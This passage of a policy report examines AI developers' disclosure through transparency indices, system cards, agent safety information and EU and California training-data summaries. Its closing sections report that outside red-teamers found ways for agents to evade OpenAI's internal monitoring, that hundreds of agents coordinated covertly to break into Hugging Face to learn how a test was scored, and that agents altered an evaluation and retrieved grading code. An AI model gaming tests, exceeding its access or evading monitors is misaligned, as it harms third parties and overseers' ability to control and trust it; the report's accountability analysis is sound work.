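| AI21 Labs | Training chips | 768 from Nvidia and 2,048 from Google | About 1,500, roughly 60% from Nvidia |
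| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | How it enforces its usage policy | Human reviewers and automated checks, leading to warnings, suspensions or bans | The model can refuse to use its image tool |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Notifies customers and gives them time to switch | Says it does not disclose this, but labels each model's stage of life |
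| Meta | Training chips | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | What the model should not do | Three categories of harmful content or advice | Not disclosed |
| Mistral | Weights | Open | Closed |

The facts these companies disclosed about their older models are still public. Anyone can read how many tokens AI21 used to train Jurassic-2, but not how many it used for Jamba, the model that replaced it in the index. AI21 also stopped disclosing figures for compute, energy and carbon emissions when it moved to Jamba. It did become more open in another way, because Jamba's weights are public and researchers can run the model themselves, whereas Jurassic-2 was closed.

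Some of these changes matter more than others. A business that builds on Amazon's models needs to know when a new version will arrive and how long it has to switch. OpenAI's earlier account of its enforcement helped outsiders judge how the company would respond to someone who repeatedly tried to misuse the model. The name of OpenAI's compute provider is less important on its own, but outsiders need it to estimate the environmental effects of training.

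Meta's disclosure about chips is not clearly worse than before. It reported 7.38 million chip-hours for Llama 4, which comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second. The number of chips alone would not allow this estimate, because it doesn't show how long they ran. Meta's other omissions are harder to excuse. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it no longer disclosed the model's training stages and objectives or the instructions it gave to people who created training data.

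Mistral's score changed for several reasons. The researchers scored Mistral 7B, an open model, in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3, a closed one, in 2025. Closing the weights directly removed only one point, and the company no longer wrote its own report. But Mistral also fell from 15 points to none on data, labour, compute and the other resources used to build its model.

Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate decline, so the examples show that companies withdrew some kinds of information but not how much they withdrew overall. Some companies also disclosed more in certain areas. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model's weights from theft, some for the first time. Jennifer Wang and colleagues had earlier found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House such protections had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. Writer gained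 11 of its 16 points on the use and effects of its model, and IBM improved in every part of the index.

The fairest measure would be the average score on the nine questions that stayed the same, for the nine companies in both editions. Wan and colleagues used these questions to compare what companies wrote, but they did not publish that average. Others can calculate it, because the Foundation Model Transparency Index team publishes the score for every indicator and developer. The average would use only 81 pairs of yes-or-no decisions, and nine questions cannot represent everything companies disclose about data, risks and use.

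### Which claims of decline hold up?

Seven of the nine companies scored in both early 2024 and mid-2025 had lower scores the second time, and the median change was a loss of six points. This suggests that most of these companies disclosed less about their main model, but the evidence does not support the claim that developers became 17 points less transparent. Harder questions could explain a loss of about six points, so the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google are weak evidence that those companies became more secretive.

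The evidence of a decline is stronger for Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which lost 29, 37 and 14 points respectively. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so a change of author cannot explain their lower scores. All three companies also disclosed specific facts about an earlier model that they did not disclose about its successor, which is consistent with their lower scores. AI21 lost fewer points, but it also stopped disclosing information about compute and energy.

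The six companies with scores in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they were still seven points above their 2023 average. That gain came mainly from AI21 and Amazon, which had the lowest scores in 2023. The other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 45 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Meta accounts for nearly all of their decline since 2023, because Anthropic's gain of 10 points and Google's gain of one nearly offset OpenAI's loss of 13.

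The comparison with 2023 is biased in both directions. In 2023 the researchers had to find every fact themselves, while in 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI could volunteer unpublished facts, which should have raised their scores. The 2025 questions were also harder, which should have lowered scores. Meta nevertheless fell from first to last among the six companies, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. All the companies faced the same questions in each edition, so harder questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large change in the rankings.

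In the same paper that reported the 21-point rise, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency among developers "has been declining for several years". That may be true, but the index has no scores from before October 2023, so it cannot support claims about earlier years.

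## What do other measures of disclosure show?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index changes too much between editions to show whether developers have become more secretive. Its total score could also hide a shift in what they disclose, as companies may now publish less about how they build models and more about the models' risks and uses. Other researchers have collected evidence on each of these subjects.

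### How developers build their models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, counts models instead of scoring companies. It uses Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, hand-picked because they advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. In February 2026, the database contained 95 models from 2025. Developers had released 80 of them without training code, the software that runs the training process, and had made the code open source for only four.

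In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. By 2023, developers withheld the code for 76 of 119 models, or 64%. The share rose to 82% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. Most of that rise came in 2024, the same year the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points. A few companies have a large effect on these shares, since OpenAI and Google produced 31 of the 95 models from 2025.

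Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Some of this secrecy dates from at least 2023, when OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4. It had published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, in 2020. The largest published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but they probably understate growth in model size because the leading companies no longer report theirs.

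The same report states that AI companies "grew less transparent this year". This claim relies on the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so it is not independent evidence of a decline.

The report also includes the Openness Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A model earns points if people can freely download and use its weights, and if its developer discloses its training methods and data. Among the 14 models shown, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 2, and K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think had the highest, 16. Only those two earned any points for data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The scores are probably raw points on a much shorter scale than the 0 to 100 that Stanford HAI describes, since the two most open models are unlikely to have earned only 16%. The index covers a single point in time, so it cannot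 show whether disclosure has declined.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison over time. It applied 24 questions from the Foundation Model Transparency Index to 41 releases from 17 model families and compared releases within the same family, so changes in the questions or in the families covered could not cause a fall in scores. Across the 24 comparisons, scores fell more often than they rose. Some families' total scores stayed the same or rose even though later releases no longer disclosed particular facts.

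The sample favours well-documented models and does not represent the whole industry. The audit also recorded what was public when the researchers looked, rather than on release day. Older models had more time to accumulate documents, which could make their successors look less well documented by comparison.

Even a developer known for openness has stopped disclosing some information. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of what developers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing, includes the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The technical report for OLMo 1 estimated emissions of 69.78 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the report for OLMo 2 estimated about 154 tonnes. The report for OLMo 3 gave no emissions estimate, although the model's 32B Think version tied for first in the Openness Index.

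None of the OLMo model cards mentioned emissions, so an auditor who read only the cards would have missed this change. *ES-Trace* counted 14 declines and seven improvements across the audit when it looked only at cards, but it warns that this method can misjudge how disclosure has changed.

### Risk tests and system cards

Developers publish much more about risk. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of the nine providers it reviewed publish numerical safety results and six compare results across versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting.

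However, the public cannot confirm that these results apply to the model a company is currently running. For example, DeepSeek ran a series of different systems under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months.

Some new disclosures cover subjects that companies used to publish almost nothing about. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that gives test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that online platforms had relied on a handful of opaque tools to detect such images. Co-author Margaret Mitchell led the 2018 paper that proposed model cards.

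Long system cards can also omit facts that earlier ones included. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a report which found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. The report also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 had become worse in comparable ways.

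### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful if it comes out with the model, because people start relying on the model immediately. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published the card three weeks later, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that an AI governance expert called it "meager".

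OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a published safety report, according to Fortune (2025). xAI has since published a card for Grok 4.1. Leading companies have skipped or delayed reports, but these cases are too few to show whether delays have become more common.

Model updates make it harder to tell when a new model card is due. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing risk tests therefore applied. Google later said it had also done further safety tests.

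A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous one.

California's SB 53 was in force by 12 February, and according to the National Law Review, its reporting duty also covers substantially modified frontier models. Outsiders could not tell whether the law required Google to issue a report that day, because they did not know which model Deep Think was running on.

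### AI agents

Many people now use models through agents, which are products that can browse websites, edit files or send messages with little supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents. They used public documents and emails with developers, and did not test the agents.

Eight of the 45 items concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries in the index. Safety information was missing most often for agents that automate business tasks (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

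Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information on outside testing for 23 agents. HubSpot, a business software company, reported that an outside firm had tested its Breeze agents for security weaknesses but did not publish the methods or results. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items.

Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which have long system cards. But tools, memory and planning can change how a model behaves, so Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model. A business that buys an agent from another company may find hundreds of pages about the model but almost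 nothing about the safety of the agent itself.

The 2024 edition used different criteria and covered a different set of agents, so the index cannot show whether disclosure about agents has improved.

### How people use models, and what goes wrong

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. The organisations include the main American developers except xAI, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). The researchers divided four practices into 19 activities and rated the progress of the leaders in each practice separately from that of the other organisations.

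| Practice | Progress by leaders, 2025–2026 | Progress by others, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

The published summary rates the other organisations' progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The ratings describe how far organisations have adopted each practice, so a company can make "significant" progress without disclosing most of what it knows.

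Sharing usage information was the only practice in which the leaders made significant progress. According to Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, this information can include the countries and industries where people use a model and what they use it for. Anthropic, for example, has published six reports on how people use Claude. Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever on AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

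Companies' reports on misuse have the same gap. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing malicious uses they have detected and stopped, such as the surveillance system in Mali that Anthropic reported. But each company chooses which cases to describe, so readers cannot calculate how common misuse is. The Partnership on AI found that companies do report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, while the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

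Companies also pay more attention to some harms than to others. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They warn about risks to entry-level jobs but have not published research on possible abuse of the workers who help build their models. They report some environmental effects, but in different ways, so readers cannot easily compare them.

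Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic did in November 2026, must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and the main risks to its business, and then file quarterly and annual reports. Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a material error or omission, so its contents have stronger legal backing than a voluntary system card. But the law is meant to protect investors rather than everyone a model affects. A company must disclose its revenue and major lawsuits, but it can leave out a model's training data or energy use if these would not matter to a reasonable investor.

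### Grades for information sharing

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators as they wished, and the institute averaged their grades.

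The table compares the information-sharing grades with those in the institute's two previous editions, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | B | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | C− | D |
| Alibaba | – | D+ | D |
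| xAI | C+ | C | D |
| DeepSeek | F | C− | D− |
| Mistral | – | – | D− |

Six of the eight companies graded in both of the latest editions received a lower grade in July 2026, while Google DeepMind and Meta improved. The eight companies' average fell from about 2.0 (a C) to 1.7 (a C−) on the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4 and a D is worth 1. The seven companies graded in all three editions averaged 2.0 in July 2025 and 1.8 a year later.

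Such a small change could come from the graders. The panel gained a new member in 2026, and its members do not have to apply fixed weights. DeepSeek's grade rose from an F to a C− in five months and then fell to a D−, which suggests that the grades are not very stable.

The grades also measure more than disclosure. The ten information-sharing indicators include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, describes how the models should behave, files a Hiroshima report and reports serious incidents. Other indicators cover the company's position on AI regulation, whether it completed the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. A company could disclose more and still get a lower grade because it opposed a safety bill. xAI's grade fell in the first edition for which it did not complete the survey.

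None of the ten indicators covers training data, compute or energy, so the index cannot show whether companies have become more secretive about how they build models.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for grades on safeguards, but it does not explain a D− for information sharing, because a developer can release a model's weights and also publish a description of how the model should behave.

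### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that were not yet in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

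These changes affect accountability more directly than transparency. The companies still publish their frameworks, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all expanded theirs. But outsiders have less to hold a company to if it has not promised to stop. One of the institute's graders wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Promises to pause can also discourage honest disclosure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher recounts. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

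By this reasoning, a company might report dangers more openly once it no longer has to stop when it finds them, but the public would have no assurance that the company would act on what it reported. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Companies would still have a financial reason to avoid finding dangers, so someone else would need to check their tests.

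### Has disclosure shifted from building to risk and use?

The evidence is fairly strong that the leading commercial developers disclose less than they used to about how they build models. The AI Index and *What Carries Forward?* both indicate a decline, using different samples and methods. Wan and colleagues also found that companies had disclosed information about data and chips for one model and withheld it for the next. IBM is a clear exception, and much of the change happened before 2025.

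Companies now disclose more about how people use their models, but most of the progress comes from a few leading companies. Reporting on what people use AI for has improved more than reporting on the resulting harms.

Findings on risk disclosure depend on which developers are studied. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed documents from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 documents had the most extensive safety sections, covering biological risks, cyberattacks and deception. But in a wider set of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered technical subjects, while often fewer than half covered subjects critical to safety. One would expect the opposite if the whole industry had shifted from disclosing technical facts to disclosing risks. The result is still compatible with the AI Index, because a developer can include a section on training data without revealing how much data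 it used.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its model card covered governance. The safety information in a card depended more on which company wrote it. Many cards also left out whether the developer had trained the model on another model's outputs, so users could not tell where its safety behaviour came from.

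Risk disclosure has also grown unevenly across subjects. The leading companies now publish long accounts of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored developers' own reporting on environmental effects, privacy and labour close to zero. It also found that their reporting on bias had declined, although model cards were invented to expose whether models treat groups of people unequally.

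## Are disclosures checked, and does anyone answer for them?

Several disclosure laws have been in force long enough to compare what they require with what developers have published. The evidence is best for training data, because the EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of it, and researchers have graded the European summaries individually.

### What developers published in Europe

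The EU's duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025 for new models. An exhaustive search described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had still published nothing in the required format. Some developers had put a paragraph or two in a model card instead, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro. The advocacy group Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the official template already required little and that companies should not be free to ignore it.

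The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Two of the three researchers who ran the January search are at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, whose public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The approach of fines is the most likely reason for the jump from 5 to 80. Microsoft published a few of the 80 early, for old models such as Phi-1 whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

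The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. Google developed 14 of them. IBM and Writer, which came first and second in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developed six, and the lab found no summary from either company. The list is preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist, because companies publish them in different places and the lab describes finding them as its largest challenge.

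The lab uses 242 checks to grade each summary from A+ to F on transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias (France) | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
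| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The graders work from the published document and cannot inspect a company's datasets. A high grade therefore means that a summary is informative, but it is only weak evidence that the summary is true.

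### A thin summary beside a full one

OpenAI finished its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. In response to the form's request for a list of large public datasets, OpenAI wrote one sentence: "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." Common Crawl is a free archive of billions of web pages, and many developers use it.

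The Swiss National AI Institute filled in the same form for Apertus 1.5, an open model, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). It names and describes 18 large datasets and gives the licence for each. For the smaller ones, it says: "The exhaustive list of pre-training datasets is accessible on our GitHub."

| Question on the form | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
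|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | 18, with licences |
| Commercial licences from rights holders | "Other" | None |
| Private datasets from third parties | Yes, none named | None |
| Websites crawled | Types of site, no domain names | Used crawlers, no details |
| Users' data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | None |
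| AI-generated data | Yes, from GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and unnamed models | Yes, no details |

OpenAI's answer on websites is the most serious omission. The EU template asks for the top 10% of domains by amount of content, but OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources". The Swiss form's question on licences has boxes only for yes and no, but OpenAI ticked a third box and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content.

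The Swiss summary has gaps too. The institute ticked the boxes for crawlers and AI-generated data but left out the details. It also promises to exclude "share-alike" licences, which require people to release whatever they build on the data under the same terms, yet it lists one speech dataset as partly share-alike. It says it used only the permitted parts of two other mixed datasets, but doesn't say so for this one. Anyone can spot this and ask about it because the institute named the dataset, whereas OpenAI gives readers much less detail to question.

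The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The Swiss institute set out to build a model entirely from open data, so it has no licence deals to protect and little to lose by naming its sources. Apertus shows that a developer can fill in the form properly, but it doesn't show that a commercial developer could do so without hurting its business.

### What developers published in California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a legal note on Mondaq, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each posted a document by then. The documents vary a lot in quality, but early compliance was therefore better than in Europe, even though California's law sets no penalty.

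OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in under 300 words. OpenAI reports that its datasets contain "trillions of tokens" and include data that "may be protected by copyright". Shen and colleagues compared this summary with Google's and Anthropic's. They found that Google's is similarly brief and applies to everything from Search to YouTube to Gemini. They considered Anthropic's the most detailed, but still not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, went through the statute's items one by one in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025).

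The first filings may set a precedent. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would post and would probably base their own documents on it. If nobody challenges a 300-word summary, it becomes an accepted way to comply.

OpenAI's two filings also give different dates for the start of its data collection. In California, it reports that it started in approximately 2018. In its EU summary for Astra, it reports that crawled data was collected from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, though OpenAI was not founded until December 2015. The 2013 date may refer to web pages that someone else archived and OpenAI later obtained, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either document, and no authority has to compare them.

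Compliance with SB 53 is harder to judge. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a safety framework. Anthropic, which had endorsed the law, published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. But the law also requires a company to follow its framework, which is harder to see from outside. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The attorney general can seek penalties, according to the law firm Steptoe, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation.

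SB 53 may also have produced few new documents. Companies that already include the required information in a system card comply without writing anything else, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It is therefore hard to tell whether a developer published something because of the law or would have published it anyway.

### Do lists of datasets help anyone?

Even a complete list of what is in a training dataset might not make developers accountable. Will Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such a list reveals little about why the data is there. Developers build datasets through a series of improvised decisions and afterwards describe the process as if it had been orderly. Readers of that description cannot see that the developers could have decided differently, so they cannot contest the decisions.

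Orr's best example is the web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own but do not disclose how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A model trained on those pages would reflect that bias, and a list of domains would not explain what caused the bias.

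OpenAI's summary for Astra supports his point. The company repeatedly says it filtered its data for "quality and safety" but doesn't explain what counts as quality. Someone had to decide, for instance, whether a forum post in dialect was good enough to keep. The developers of Apertus came closer to answering Orr by publishing much of the code that prepares and filters their data. An outsider can run that code to see what it removes, but can't learn from it why the team set a filter at a particular level.

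The reply to Orr is that the EU summary has a narrower purpose. Under the AI Act, it should help people with legitimate interests exercise and enforce their rights, so it should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". A newspaper that wants to know whether Apertus was trained on its articles can download the public web dataset that the institute names, search for its web address, and check whether the institute's filters removed it. If its articles are still there, it can complain, negotiate or sue without knowing what the developers were thinking.

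The same newspaper could do much less with OpenAI's summary. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so the newspaper can block it from now on. But OpenAI does not list the domains it crawled, so the newspaper cannot tell what the company took in the past. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* also criticizes the template itself for replacing the precise figures the group had proposed with broad ranges.

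Orr is right about bias, and his critics are right about copyright as long as the summary names its sources. Naming the sources should come first, because outsiders cannot judge a developer's reasons for choosing its data without knowing what it chose.

Companies can also disclose so broadly that the disclosure stops being useful. Shen and colleagues compare this to food labels in the United States. After food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them reported it as an ingredient because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring it than for leaving it out. OpenAI's statement that its data "may" include copyrighted works and personal information is almost certainly true and protects the company in the same way, but authors can't use it to find out whether the data includes their work.

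### Who can check a claim?

The ways to check a developer's statement differ mainly in who chooses the checker and what the checker can see.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The law | The public | Documents on request; the model itself if the Commission orders an evaluation |
| Outside evaluator | Usually the developer | The developer, donors or a government | Whatever the developer allows |
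| Certification audit | The developer | The developer | Management records within an agreed scope |
| Independent researcher | The researcher | A university or funder | The public product, or open weights |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | Nobody | Whatever the job already gives access to |
| Lawsuit | The opposing party, under a judge | The parties | Records relevant to the case |

Among regulators, the EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. It can also fine developers for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so embellishing a reply to the AI Office is riskier than embellishing a system card.

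The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* contrasts them with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. His firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he saw the process from their side. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

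A shortage of skilled staff will probably limit these powers more than the law does. Shen and colleagues point out that American food regulators employ many scientists and still find it too expensive to verify a large share of food labels, while most agencies have few or no AI experts.

A developer can invite outside specialists to test its models or safeguards. A recent example is METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one each from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

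No one outside OpenAI could have found these gaps by reading its system cards. But OpenAI could have refused to admit the researchers. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

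The law does little to change who chooses the evaluator, and the developer makes that choice under both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they may report that they used none. The Code generally expects signatories to use independent evaluators for systemic-risk models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

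An auditor compares a company's statements with its records. Auditors do this for management processes when they certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI industry has no routine audit, comparable to a financial audit, that checks the figures in a system card or data summary.

Training data is especially difficult to audit. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a court let authors search the training data for their work. An inspector would probably search for exact passages, but this can miss paraphrases, translations and copies with small changes. Shen and colleagues describe two methods that could help. A publisher can plant unique strings of text in its pages and later test whether a model has learned them, without the developer's help. A developer could also create a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and afterwards prove that it used only that data. This second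 method still needs research before it is practical for large models, and a tiny change to the text would change the fingerprint.

**Independent researchers.** Researchers can also test a model without an invitation, but companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw could lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Such a promise is easy for a developer to make, but the developer can withdraw it. A legal right would protect researchers even when their work embarrasses the company. Neither a promise nor a legal right of this kind would give researchers access to training data or internal tests.

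Employees already know things that all the other checkers have to request. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to act, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. An employee in data licensing, for example, may not be covered at all.

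### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The incident is the most important test so far of whether the public finds out about a serious failure inside an AI company, and of what happens next.

METR published the most detailed public account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

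These findings suggest that OpenAI's methods for isolating and watching its agents had failed, because hundreds of them had coordinated. A break-in by a single agent would instead have suggested a fault in that agent. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Without METR, the public would have relied on the company's own interpretation of its agents' behaviour.

In another event, on 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Hugging Face could have reported the attack on its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could have reported this event.

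No American law clearly required anyone to report the break-in. California had concluded that SB 53 did not apply, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

The rules in Europe are also unclear. The Code of Practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but the agents were being tested, not used in a product on the EU market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree.

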